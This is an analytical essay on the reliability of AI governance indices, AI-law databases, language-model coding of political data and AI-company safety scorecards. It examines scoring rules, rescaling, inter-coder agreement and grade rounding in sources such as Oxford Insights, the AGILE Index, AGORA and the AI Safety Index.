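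Most of the growth in the Global South is also in the documents that are hardest to code. Non-binding documents, typically strategies and guidelines, make up 78% of the framework cases there, and deciding whether a strategy covers labour rights takes more judgement than deciding whether a labour law does. Even simple counts need care. The first edition recorded frameworks on gender and AI in 24 countries and the second recorded them in 55, a gain of 31, but the Center reports 29 new countries. The other two may be countries that only the second edition covers.

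Some of the published percentages are also more precise than the evidence allows. The Center says that African governments have implemented 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills, and 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. These figures match 19 out of 29 and 9 out of 44. If those are the counts, changing one answer about labour and skills would move that percentage by more than three points.

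According to the first report, a new edition would appear every year until 2030, and the second would cover the year to November 2024. The second edition came two years after the first and covers the period to September 2025. A forecaster relying on the promised schedule would have expected an edition in 2025, but none appeared.

### Oxford Insights' new framework

Oxford Insights compiles its index centrally, largely from figures that other organisations publish, so it can cover 195 countries without hiring anyone in most of them. But a score may combine data of different ages and quality, and errors in the source data carry over into the index.

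The 2024 edition covered 188 countries. Its 40 indicators fell under three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure (Tashkent Times, 2025). UCLA describes the scores as simple averages, taken first within each dimension, then within each pillar, then across the pillars. The technology sector pillar therefore counted as much as the government pillar.

The 2025 edition has six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Credit Libanais describes policy capacity as the ability to design and carry out AI policies that follow a clear national vision, and governance as having clear principles for shaping how AI is developed and adopted. Because two of the six pillars are now explicitly about policy, a country with good policy documents and few AI companies should generally score higher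 than before.

Equal weights at each level give indicators unequal weights in the total, because the 69 indicators can't be divided evenly among the 14 dimensions. If Oxford Insights still uses simple averages throughout, an indicator counts for 1/36 of the total when its dimension has three indicators and its pillar has two dimensions, but 1/144 when its dimension has eight indicators and its pillar has three dimensions.

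Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) treats the country's seven-place rise as a sign of growing confidence in its AI policy. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes a 16-place rise to stronger policies, digital infrastructure and wider use of AI in government. As with Ukraine's rise, the ranks alone don't show how much of either gain came from the new indicators.

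Oxford Insights could largely have settled this by applying the new framework to the previous year's data, at least for the indicators that existed then, and publishing both rankings. Rescoring a previous year would be much easier for an index built from public datasets than for one that would have to send researchers back to 135 countries.

The index had also been corrected before the December 2025 error. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) state in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* that their 20 December version made minor corrections to one published two weeks earlier. A forecasting question that will be settled using the index is better if it specifies the version or allows a month for corrections.

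### The AGILE Index: strict rules and a moving scale

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) publish unusually explicit coding rules in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*. They scored 12 of the 43 indicators by reading public documents. One of these indicators gives a country 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for a published draft, and 0 for neither. Indonesia planned a law but had published no draft, so it got 0. South Korea had passed a law that would not take effect until January 2026, so it got 50.

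Outsiders can check much of the coding against rules like these, and doing so reveals problems. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its obligations did not yet apply in March 2025, when Zeng and colleagues collected their data. They still gave full marks to countries under the Act, but gave South Korea only half marks for a law whose obligations also did not yet apply. They also list Norway among the countries enforcing the Act, although Norway is not an EU member and had not yet brought the Act into its own law.

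The American score is harder to reconstruct. Zeng and colleagues say the United States fell from first to second place, behind China, mainly because of its looser approach to AI legislation. They cite the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which left the country drafting new legislation and lowered its score on an indicator. But their scoring rules use the United States as an example of a country that gets 100 because it has a comprehensive AI law in force. The two passages can't both describe the same score, and one may be left over from the previous edition. A second coder working separately would probably have caught such an error.

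It is possible to estimate what such a decision is worth. The indicator is one of three in its dimension, the dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four. Dropping from 100 to 50 therefore costs

$$\frac{50}{3 \times 7 \times 4} \approx 0.6$$

points of the total, before the scores are rescaled. A single judgement of this size matters only when two countries are very close.

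The rescaling itself creates a larger problem for comparisons over time. Zeng and colleagues convert a country's result $x$ on most measures into

$$50 + 25 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the countries in the index and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Take a country with a raw result of 60 when the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 20. It gets 62.5. If weaker countries join and the average falls to 40, the same country gets 75 without doing anything. Between 2024 and 2025 the index grew from 14 countries to 40.

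Zeng and colleagues sensibly compare the ranks of the original 14 countries instead of their scores, but those ranks can also shift for technical reasons. Nine indicators are new but the total rose by only four, so at least five old ones must have been dropped or merged. Adding countries also changes the average and spread of each measure by different amounts.

Zeng and colleagues estimate missing data, either by applying the average growth rate to the previous year's figure or by using the country's own score on related indicators. This keeps countries with missing data in the ranking, but the researchers publish no range of uncertainty to show which scores depend on these estimates.

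Some indicators probably measure something other than governance. A country loses points when databases record more AI incidents there, and those databases rely heavily on published reports, so an active press can lower the score. Public trust in AI and optimism about it raise the score for governance effectiveness. Indonesians express more trust in AI than Swedes do, but that may be weak evidence of which government regulates AI better.

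### The Center for AI and Digital Policy's tiers

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) began by rating 30 countries on 12 metrics. The 2021 edition covered 50 countries and drew on more than 100 experts, about two per country on average. The Center publishes results as tiers, which avoids false precision about whether a country is 14th or 15th. But as with Freedom House's categories, a small difference at a tier boundary can look like a large one.

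The Center also campaigns for particular policies, including a right to contest adverse algorithmic decisions, liability rules for AI, and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. Its ratings are best read as a measure of how closely a country follows that broad programme, which is more clearly defined than good governance in general. The programme changes, though. Zeng and colleagues note that a recent edition added a metric on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, so a country that hasn't signed can fall behind others without changing any policy.

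### Where the indices disagree

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and adoption, which mostly use quantitative data, from indices of governance, ethics and democratic values, which involve more qualitative judgement. A few cover both. The AGILE Index and Oxford Insights' index are mixed in this way, while the Global Index and the Center's tiers mainly cover governance, ethics and democratic values. The two pairs are therefore likely to disagree most about countries that are strong in AI development and adoption but weak in governance, or the reverse.

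The table compares the Global Index with Oxford Insights' 2025 index for five countries. The ranges come from combining published scores with two known ranks. Nigeria is 38th with 45.93 points (Whitehead, *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, 2026), and Jordan is 49th with 40.46 (Jordan News, *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*, 2026). China and Egypt fall between Nigeria and Jordan.

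| Country | Global Index 2026 (of 135) | Oxford Insights 2025 (of 195) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 41st–47th | 8th |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 23rd–36th | Below 60th |
| Nigeria | 38th | Below Egypt |
| Egypt | 42nd–48th | 52nd |
| South Africa | 77th | Below Egypt |

China has the largest gap between indices, and it ranks first in the AGILE Index. Oxford Insights and the AGILE Index give credit for infrastructure, research and industry, where China is among the world's strongest countries. The Global Center gives no credit for a supercomputer, but it gives credit for civil society engagement and includes V-Dem's ratings in its outside data.

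Readers may also suspect home bias, because Chinese institutes produce the AGILE Index with Chinese public money. China's 8th place in a British index suggests that the choice of indicators explains much of its high rank, since the gap between 8th and 1st is smaller than the gap between the forties and 8th. But Zeng and colleagues attribute China's rise to its "more consistent and stable" policies, in contrast to American leniency, and a team's nationality could affect that kind of judgement.

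The Kyrgyz Republic, by contrast, scores surprisingly high on the Global Index. With 51.64 points it is second in Asia, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* puts Kazakhstan first in Central Asia and 60th in the world on Oxford Insights' index, so the Kyrgyz Republic must be lower on that index. The January correction moved Ukraine by one place and the Philippines by six, so it is unlikely to have closed the gap. A probable reason for the high score is the country's new Digital Code, which includes rules on AI. The country adopted it in the summer of 2025, just before the Global Index's evidence period ended. A new law adds a lot to a country's score on indicators of legislation but little on indicators of computing power.

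The two indices differ less on Africa than the headlines suggest. Egypt led the continent in Oxford Insights' December ranking, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, while Nigeria leads it in the Global Index. But Nigeria's lead there is under five points, in a part of the ranking where neighbouring countries are only about half a point apart. Ranks in the Global Index also depend heavily on the weights, so it is hardly surprising that the two indices order countries differently.

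Ireland is third in the Global Index, but Zeng and colleagues class it as a "governance shortfaller". They hold that governance should match a country's level of AI development, and they judge that Ireland's policies lag behind its research and industry. Brazil is 11th in the Global Index but was among the lower-ranked of the 14 countries that Zeng and colleagues first assessed, where its smaller AI sector lowers its score.

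As with democracy scores, a correlation across all the shared countries would make the indices look more alike than these cases do, because rich countries usually do well on everything and the publishers share some of their data. Shared data raises the correlation without adding independent opinions. The first Global Index and the 2025 AGILE Index both used the World Bank's governance indicators. Zeng and colleagues also use the Global Data Barometer, a survey of how countries govern and share data that itself relies on national researchers. *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, by EWMI, one of the regional partners, reports that others have built the Global Index into their own indices.

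A better test would compare only the questions that different teams coded separately, such as whether a country has a national AI law. Africa would be a good place to start, because two teams have now looked separately for many of the same documents there. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes a new index for which 97 policy fellows researched all 54 African states, and the Global Index covers 39 African countries.

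### The case for publishing anyway

Adams and colleagues acknowledged in the first edition that any index is limited by the available data and subject to cultural and political biases. The founder of the Paris Peace Forum, who had once created an index himself, wrote in the foreword that all such methods are "more akin to the famous sausage factory than any scientific protocol".

The main defence of these scores is that without them there would often be no information at all. Before 2024 there was little comparable information about AI policy in much of Africa, the Caribbean and Central Asia, and an index restricted to countries with several qualified coders would probably leave out the places outsiders know least about. *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, from IDRC, the Canadian agency that helped to fund the index, stresses that 160 researchers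 gathered information from 138 countries and jurisdictions. According to *Invitation to Collaborate*, the findings informed national AI strategies in Colombia and Kenya. A government drafting a strategy can use a list of other countries' laws even if their scores are rough.

The Center also makes its work open to challenge. It planned to release all the evidence behind the second edition for reuse, and in its press release it offers to put readers in touch with their local researcher. The first edition thanked its contributors by name, whereas V-Dem keeps its coders anonymous. Openness makes honest mistakes easier to correct, but it also makes it easier for a government unhappy with its score to identify and contact the researchers.

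Relying on one researcher is also less of a problem for some questions than for others. Whether a government has published an AI strategy is close to a fact, so asking five people to confirm it would be wasteful. The less reliable answers are those that depend on a threshold, such as "partially", and those for which the researcher missed a document. A second coder could check the threshold answers with fairly little effort from the evidence files, but finding missing documents would take a new search by someone who reads the language.

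## Counts and databases of AI laws, and language models as coders

The researcher who scored Georgia had to decide whether a central bank order amounted to a national AI framework. Counting laws seems easier, since a parliament either passed a statute or didn't. Little and Meng preferred election results to expert ratings for much the same reason. Several organisations now track AI governance by listing documents and tagging their contents.

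Readers who distrust a total can name the law missing from it, and compilers can apply a new counting rule to old documents and recalculate the whole series. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) add, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, that people must have a shared record of existing rules to discuss sensibly which new ones are needed. But someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, and the totals depend heavily on that decision.

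### What counts as an AI law

Researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities built the AGORA database. It includes official texts, from statutes to technical standards, that deal with AI "directly and substantively". Its screeners reject a bill that mentions AI only in passing, but they can accept a law on driverless vehicles or synthetic media that never uses the words "artificial intelligence". They generally leave out older, broader laws such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but they would include a recent regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI.

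For US state laws, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a nearly opposite rule. It counts a law only if the final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Two people who run this search should get almost the same list, so the count is very reliable. It is less valid, because it could leave out a strict law on automated hiring decisions that never uses the phrase, yet include a budget that pays for one AI course. Stanford HAI accepts that the filter probably catches only part of state policy.

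Whether a count of AI laws includes a document depends on the document's form as well as its subject. Stanford HAI's count for the G20 covers enacted legislation. It lists one AI law for China and nine for Italy from 2016 to 2025, although Chinese regulators issued mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. China's low total probably reflects its practice of regulating AI through agencies more than a lack of binding rules. Stanford HAI counts national strategies separately, drawing partly on Oxford Insights, and describes that tally as a record of intent, not progress.

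These choices can also shape findings that look like facts about policy. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that federal AI documents cover finance and health care less than public administration or national security, although a panel of 272 experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable to AI risks. The documents come from AGORA, which excludes general securities law and other rules that bind a bank whether or not it uses AI. Hung and colleagues rightly warn that sectors with less coverage in the documents may not be less protected.

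### Who collects the entries and who checks them

| | Stanford AI Index 2026 | OECD.AI | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | G20 countries, plus US states | 89 state profiles | Mostly the United States |
| Records | Enacted laws, with US regulations separately | Policy instruments and their status | Proposed, enacted and defunct documents |
| Entries come from | Digital Policy Alert, and searches of state websites | Largely governments | The project's own screeners |
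| Published agreement between annotators | None apparent | None apparent | 0.83 for tags, none for screening |

OECD.AI is the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its database has long relied on officials to report their own governments' policies. Officials may know of a decree that outsiders would never find, but they have more reason to report a new strategy than the lapse of an old one. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the OECD's inventory, now called the AI Policy Navigator, often leaves out which duties an instrument imposes, on whom, and with what legal force. In 2024 Arnold and colleagues complained that existing trackers, including OECD.AI, tended not to explain how they chose their documents.

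AGORA documents its procedure much more fully. One person decides whether a document is in scope. An annotator then reads it and decides which of 77 tags apply, such as "bias" or "evaluation". A second annotator reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first.

To test the tagging, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators tag the same 21 documents, which produced 1,617 decisions to compare. They report an average of 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa that assumes much less chance agreement when nearly all the answers are "no". Scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. They also report a Guilford's g of 91.4, but that label must be wrong, because AC1 can't be lower than g for yes-or-no tags. The figure is probably plain percent agreement.

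If so, we can estimate kappa. An annotated document had about 10 of the 77 tags on average, so "yes" made up about 13% of the answers. If the test documents were typical, then

$$p_e = 0.13^2 + 0.87^2 \approx 0.77, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.914 - 0.77}{1 - 0.77} \approx 0.6.$$

This is decent agreement for legal texts, but less impressive than a score of 0.83 sounds. The test is still better than any the national indices publish, and its design is right because it compares two complete runs of the procedure, including the review.

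It doesn't cover screening, though, and the number of AI laws in a database depends on screening, not tags. Arnold and colleagues hoped to have two people screen each document when they had the capacity. Until they do, nobody knows how often a second screener would admit the same documents.

### Four totals for the United States

| What is counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI laws (Stanford HAI) | 2016–2025 | 25 |
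| Federal AI regulations, including executive orders (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 58 |
| State laws containing "artificial intelligence" (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 150 |
| Federal documents in AGORA (Hung and colleagues) | January 2020 to January 2026 | 684 |

A reader could use these figures to argue that Washington has barely legislated on AI or that it has produced a great deal of AI policy. The largest total is 27 times the smallest, even though it covers a shorter period.

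Most of the difference probably comes from bills that never passed. AGORA aims to include every federal bill within its scope since 2020, and most bills fail. *AI Watermarking* (2026) followed 43 proposals on labelling AI-generated content, ten of them in the US Congress. Seven became law (the EU's AI Act and six state laws). None of the ten federal bills did, so they would appear only in a count that includes proposals.

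AGORA also includes regulations, executive orders and some agency documents. Stanford HAI counts the annual defence authorisation act, a huge law with AI provisions scattered through it, as one law, while AGORA's staff divide it into separate entries. An act with 15 distinct AI provisions could add 15 entries to AGORA and one law to Stanford HAI's count.

Both totals are valid, but they measure different things. Hung and colleagues describe theirs as a measure of documentary attention, so it suits questions about what worries officials. The count of 25 laws is a closer measure of obligations, though it doesn't capture how demanding each law is.

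Totals from different editions are just as hard to compare. A chart from the 2024 AI Index, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reproduces, covers AI laws in 128 countries. The 2026 edition covers only the G20, and Stanford HAI warns that its method has changed since 2025. Because the 2026 edition publishes the whole series from 2016 under the new method, it is safest to take every year from that edition, but readers can't make up for its narrower coverage. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that regulate AI without hosting a leading developer, and the G20 count includes only 11 of them.

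### Repeals, delays and weak enforcement

Stanford HAI describes 2025 as the year in which US federal policy turned towards deregulation, but it counts 58 federal regulations for that year, 28 of them issued by the Executive Office of the President. Those it highlights include an order telling agencies to suspend or rescind actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy, an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and an export control rule that the Trump administration withdrew in May. The count apparently includes orders to remove rules and keeps rules that are later withdrawn.

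A simple count would also hide delays and differences in content, because it would treat the following three state laws as one each. Colorado's governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and in 2025 the state pushed its main compliance dates back to mid-2026. Texas removed most duties on private companies from its AI bill before passing it. Montana's "right to compute" law limits how far the government can restrict people's use of computing and AI.

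AGORA lists each document's status as "Proposed", "Enacted" or "Defunct". According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, "Enacted" includes laws that have yet to take effect, so Colorado's delay wouldn't change the entry, but repeal would. The file records a document's latest status and the date of that status, with no separate date of enactment. A law that passed in 2023 and lapsed in 2025 would therefore be missing from a count of laws enacted in 2023.

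Researchers can avoid this by using the version of the data from the date they are studying. For example, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), published in June, is version 1.30.0, so a forecaster studying an earlier date would need an older version.

Schwab and colleagues went further than the big databases by coding individual provisions. Sixteen of their 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required any model developer to evaluate its models. They also recorded confirmed absences, whereas a blank in most databases could mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked.

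But recording whether a provision is binding, whom it binds and what happens to those who break it requires the kind of judgement that counting was supposed to avoid. Doing this for thousands of documents is expensive, so people have turned to language models.

### Two models and 53 questions about democracy

The most careful test on national scores is in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* by Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025). They asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, to answer 53 of V-Dem's expert-coded questions for 171 countries in 2023. The prompts contained V-Dem's own wording and answer options and a short introduction, but no documents, so the answers had to come from what the models had learned in training. This cost less than €150, while they estimate that human coders would have cost several tens of thousands of euros.

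The correlation between a model's 53 answers for a country and V-Dem's final scores averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama. Both models matched V-Dem best in countries where its coders agreed with each other. Where the coders disagreed, the models' answers were further from V-Dem's scores, and they differed in opposite directions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with V-Dem | 0.64 | 0.5 |
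| Average difference from V-Dem, in scale points | 0.28 lower | 0.5 higher |
| Countries where the difference had that direction | About 80% | 97% |

Weidmann and colleagues avoid calling these differences errors, because V-Dem could be wrong. But V-Dem's scores lay between those of the two models, so the models can't both be right. Vague questions were not the only source of the differences. In El Salvador and Niger, which they examined more closely, the models differed from V-Dem as much on relatively observable matters, such as bans on parties, as on subtle ones.

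Averaging the two models reduced the typical difference to about 0.1 because their errors partly cancelled. One was 0.28 too low and the other 0.5 too high, which average to 0.11 too high. Two pessimistic models would have given a pessimistic average. Weidmann and colleagues point out that researchers have to compare the models with human coders to learn which way each one leans before they can combine them sensibly.

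The correlations may also overstate how well the models code. The researchers used a V-Dem release that came out after both models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have copied the 2023 scores. They could have seen the 2022 scores, though, which are nearly the same for most countries. But Weidmann and colleagues found a similar pattern for scores that had changed since 2022. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably match V-Dem better. Still, knowing more about a country doesn't by itself remove a tendency to judge strictly or generously.

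### Models that read AI policy documents

Coding a law should be easier than coding a regime, because the model has the text in front of it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) used a model to find speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. On 538 speeches, the model agreed almost perfectly with the lead human coder about which were relevant (kappa 0.947). On a second set of 190 speeches, which the researchers deliberately filled with borderline cases, kappa against another human coder was 0.679. Both figures are valid but measure different things, so anyone quoting one should also say how hard the texts were.

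The largest language-model coding exercise on AI governance uses AGORA's documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how researchers from MIT and Georgetown compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents by risk, sector and other features. Six documents are very few for choosing among five models, let alone for estimating how often the chosen model is wrong about rare categories. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the results, says that a systematic validation study is still under way. Hung and colleagues later took their 684 federal documents from this project.

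A much larger test is possible without any new human coding. AGORA's human annotators have already tagged many of the same documents by field of application, using categories about as broad as the sectors that the MIT team gave Claude. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how well they agree on hundreds of documents.

Kappe and Dzebo (2025), in *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?*, tried something similar on four climate policy documents at the Stockholm Environment Institute. Their tool matched their own analysis about 85% of the time. They had reworded their questions over about ten runs per document until the answers improved, apparently using the same four documents, so the match would probably be lower on new documents. Repeated runs gave consistent answers in 69% to 90% of cases. Sometimes three or four runs agreed and one differed, and they couldn't find out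 why.

Unclear coding rules are part of the difficulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and people and models had trouble with the same ambiguous texts. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both. Before hiring coders, an index publisher could run several models on a draft questionnaire and rewrite the questions on which they disagree.

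### A model can agree with itself and be wrong

The first results from the MIT and Georgetown project ranked "governance failure", meaning the failure of institutions to keep AI under control, among the risks that AI documents cover most. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns that the model's interpretation of the category was too poor for this finding to be reliable. The team also found that the model overstated coverage in documents with governance-related language, which nearly every document in a governance database contains.

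Running the same model again would probably have produced the same finding, because every run would share the misunderstanding. A person who read a few of the documents could have spotted the problem in an afternoon.

Hung and colleagues used instructions that address this mistake by counting a document that describes governance structures only if it explains how those structures might fail. They still found governance among the better-covered risks, but without a larger validation it is hard to know how much of that result is real.

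Using several models is only a partial remedy, because models make some of the same errors. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of instruction files for AI programming tools, reports kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 between models and 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which classified the outcomes of research questions in astronomy, two human readers had a kappa of 0.17, while two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60.

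When two readers can hardly agree on what the categories mean, the models' agreement more likely reflects a shared interpretation than a correct one, although the models might also be more careful than the people. A publisher that reported only agreement between models would look more reliable than V-Dem, even though its scores could be worse.

### When the model changes

Suppose a publisher had coded one edition with GPT-4o and the next with Llama-3.1. Going by Weidmann and colleagues' averages, the typical country would have gained

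$$0.28 + 0.50 = 0.78$$

points on each question without changing at all. On a scale from 0 to 4 that is about a fifth of the range, or very roughly five times the recent fall in V-Dem's global average that political scientists have been arguing about.

Upgrading to a newer model from the same company could have the same effect on a smaller scale, and companies retire old models whether or not an index still depends on them. V-Dem has a similar problem when a coder leaves, but its coders leave a few at a time, and those who remain link the old scores to the new ones. A publisher that relies on one model replaces its whole panel at once when it changes models.

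Publishers can prepare for model changes by recording the exact version they use, as Weidmann and colleagues did for GPT-4o, or by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. When they have to switch, they can run the old and new models on the same edition and publish both sets of scores. They can also recode every past year with the new model, since at €150 a year two decades of V-Dem's questions would cost about €3,000.

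Recoding past years with a newer model can introduce hindsight bias. If the model's training data covers a country's 2021 coup, it may rate that country lower for 2015. Human coders have hindsight too, but recoding with a new model would change all the old scores at once. The risk is smaller for AI laws, because the model can work from a dated text, provided that its instructions confine it to that text.

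### Models that assist human coders

AGORA uses a commercial language model more narrowly, to draft summaries of each document and its parts. People then review the summaries, and the database flags any that nobody has checked yet. People still apply the tags, though the Emerging Technology Observatory may have a model suggest them in future. If it does, it should rerun the agreement test, because two annotators who start from the same suggestions will agree more often, whether or not the suggestions are good.

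Maerz and Weidmann propose a larger role for models at V-Dem in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*. V-Dem's coders give a number without recording the facts behind it, so readers can't check their reasons as they can with a Freedom House report. Under the proposal, a model with web access would collect background information, with references, for each country, year and question. Coders would verify and rank the items, so readers could see the basis for each rating. Maerz and Weidmann outline a pilot using the 2026 edition, on influential questions whose answers depend on events. The model would also suggest provisional ratings, and Maerz and Weidmann would compare these with the human ones. They would then run an experiment during the next round of coding.

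This could fix one of V-Dem's weaknesses while leaving the judgement to people. It could also reduce the independence between coders that V-Dem's measurement model needs. Five coders who read the same briefing may all miss an event it leaves out, and their ratings will then agree more closely. The model would treat that agreement as greater reliability and narrow its uncertainty intervals. The planned experiment could check for this if V-Dem gave the briefing to a random half of each country's coders and compared the level and spread of the two groups' ratings.

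## Grades for AI companies

Governments publish their laws, but AI companies decide how much to disclose about their safety tests, their training data and what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. People who score companies therefore depend heavily on these disclosures, and they often can't tell whether a company that discloses little is careless or only secretive.

Four scorecards cover most of the leading developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, grades companies' safety practices from A+ to F. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The AI Pluralism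 Index, described in *Measuring What Matters*, scores how much influence people have over the AI systems that affect them.

| Scorecard | Items scored | Who scores | Published agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Seven outside experts, whose grades the institute averages | None |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Two researchers separately, who then settle differences | 89.4% |
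| SaferAI's ratings | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | One researcher, then two reviewers | None |
| AI Pluralism Index, 2025 pilot | About a dozen producers | Coders, with a second coder for a sample | Promised |

### Seven reviewers and nine companies

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence into six grading sheets, one per domain: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts in AI research and governance then gave every company a letter grade in each domain they had agreed to cover. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within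 each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers decide how much each indicator matters so that they can emphasise what they think is most critical, and it acknowledges that this makes grades less consistent. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades if one cares most about outside testing and the other about rewards for people who report flaws. Even if the institute published how often its reviewers disagreed, readers couldn't tell whether the disagreements were about evidence or priorities.

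The Future of Life Institute names the reviewers for its AI Safety Index but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the index's inter-coder reliability. They can't tell, for example, whether Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment came from reviewers who all gave a C+ or from a mixture of As and Ds. V-Dem releases its coders' individual ratings without their names. The institute could similarly release each domain's grades without names and in random order, which would take almost no effort and would show how closely the reviewers agreed.

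Readers also don't know who graded which domain, and this matters most when they compare domains. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and no company got more than a D+ for it. The low grades may well be fair, since nobody has shown how to control AI systems much more capable than people. But if the reviewers who chose this domain are stricter than the others, that also lowers every company's grade in it. Comparisons of companies within a domain are safer, because the same reviewers graded all of them.

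All the reviewers read the same grading sheets, so if the staff missed a document, every reviewer probably missed it. The staff apply the same search rules to each company and add a summary of Chinese regulation to each domain for reviewers who don't know it well. The pool of experts is also small. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, led the work on the AGILE Index of national AI governance.

### How OpenAI lost its plus

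The grades for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
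| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

All 17 scores fit a rule of rounding down to a letter grade. For example, 2.66 is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have had a better grade in Summer 2026. One of the institute's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, but only Mistral would have failed with rounding to the nearest letter.

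OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, enough to cross the grade boundary at 2.3, and the institute printed a downward arrow beside its grade. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud had larger drops but got no arrow because neither crossed a boundary. A forecasting question about OpenAI's letter grade would have depended on that 0.03-point drop.

Small differences in a few grades are enough to produce a change of that size. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain, so that 30 grades went into each company's overall score. If one reviewer lowers one grade by a single step, such as from B to B−, the overall score falls by 0.3/30 = 0.01. Three such changes would remove the plus from OpenAI's grade.

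The panel also changed, as two of the eight Winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone graded every domain, the six who stayed gave OpenAI the same grades as before, and the newcomer agreed with their average. OpenAI would still have lost 0.03 if the two who left had rated it 0.12 higher than the other six, a gap of less than half a grade step.

Suppose also that a reviewer's grade typically differs from the panel's average by half a point. If these differences are independent, the average of 30 grades has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.09$, and the change between two editions has a standard error of about 0.13. On these assumptions, the three leading companies' grades didn't measurably change, the changes for Meta and Z.ai are borderline, and only xAI and DeepSeek clearly did worse.

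Even those two falls could partly reflect stricter reviewers. Six of the eight companies got a lower grade for risk assessment than in Winter. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from B to C+, and all three Chinese companies dropped to F. The companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly. But the institute's staff write that models crossed alarming thresholds in early 2026, and a reviewer could reasonably decide that tests good enough for a 2025 model are no longer enough. Little and Meng suspect a similar shift in standards among democracy coders.

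The institute makes comparison over time easier by keeping its questions stable. It carried over all 35 indicators from the Winter edition and added two, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military uses of AI. Both new indicators are in the current harms domain, so grades for that domain are the least comparable between the editions.

### Credit for answering the survey

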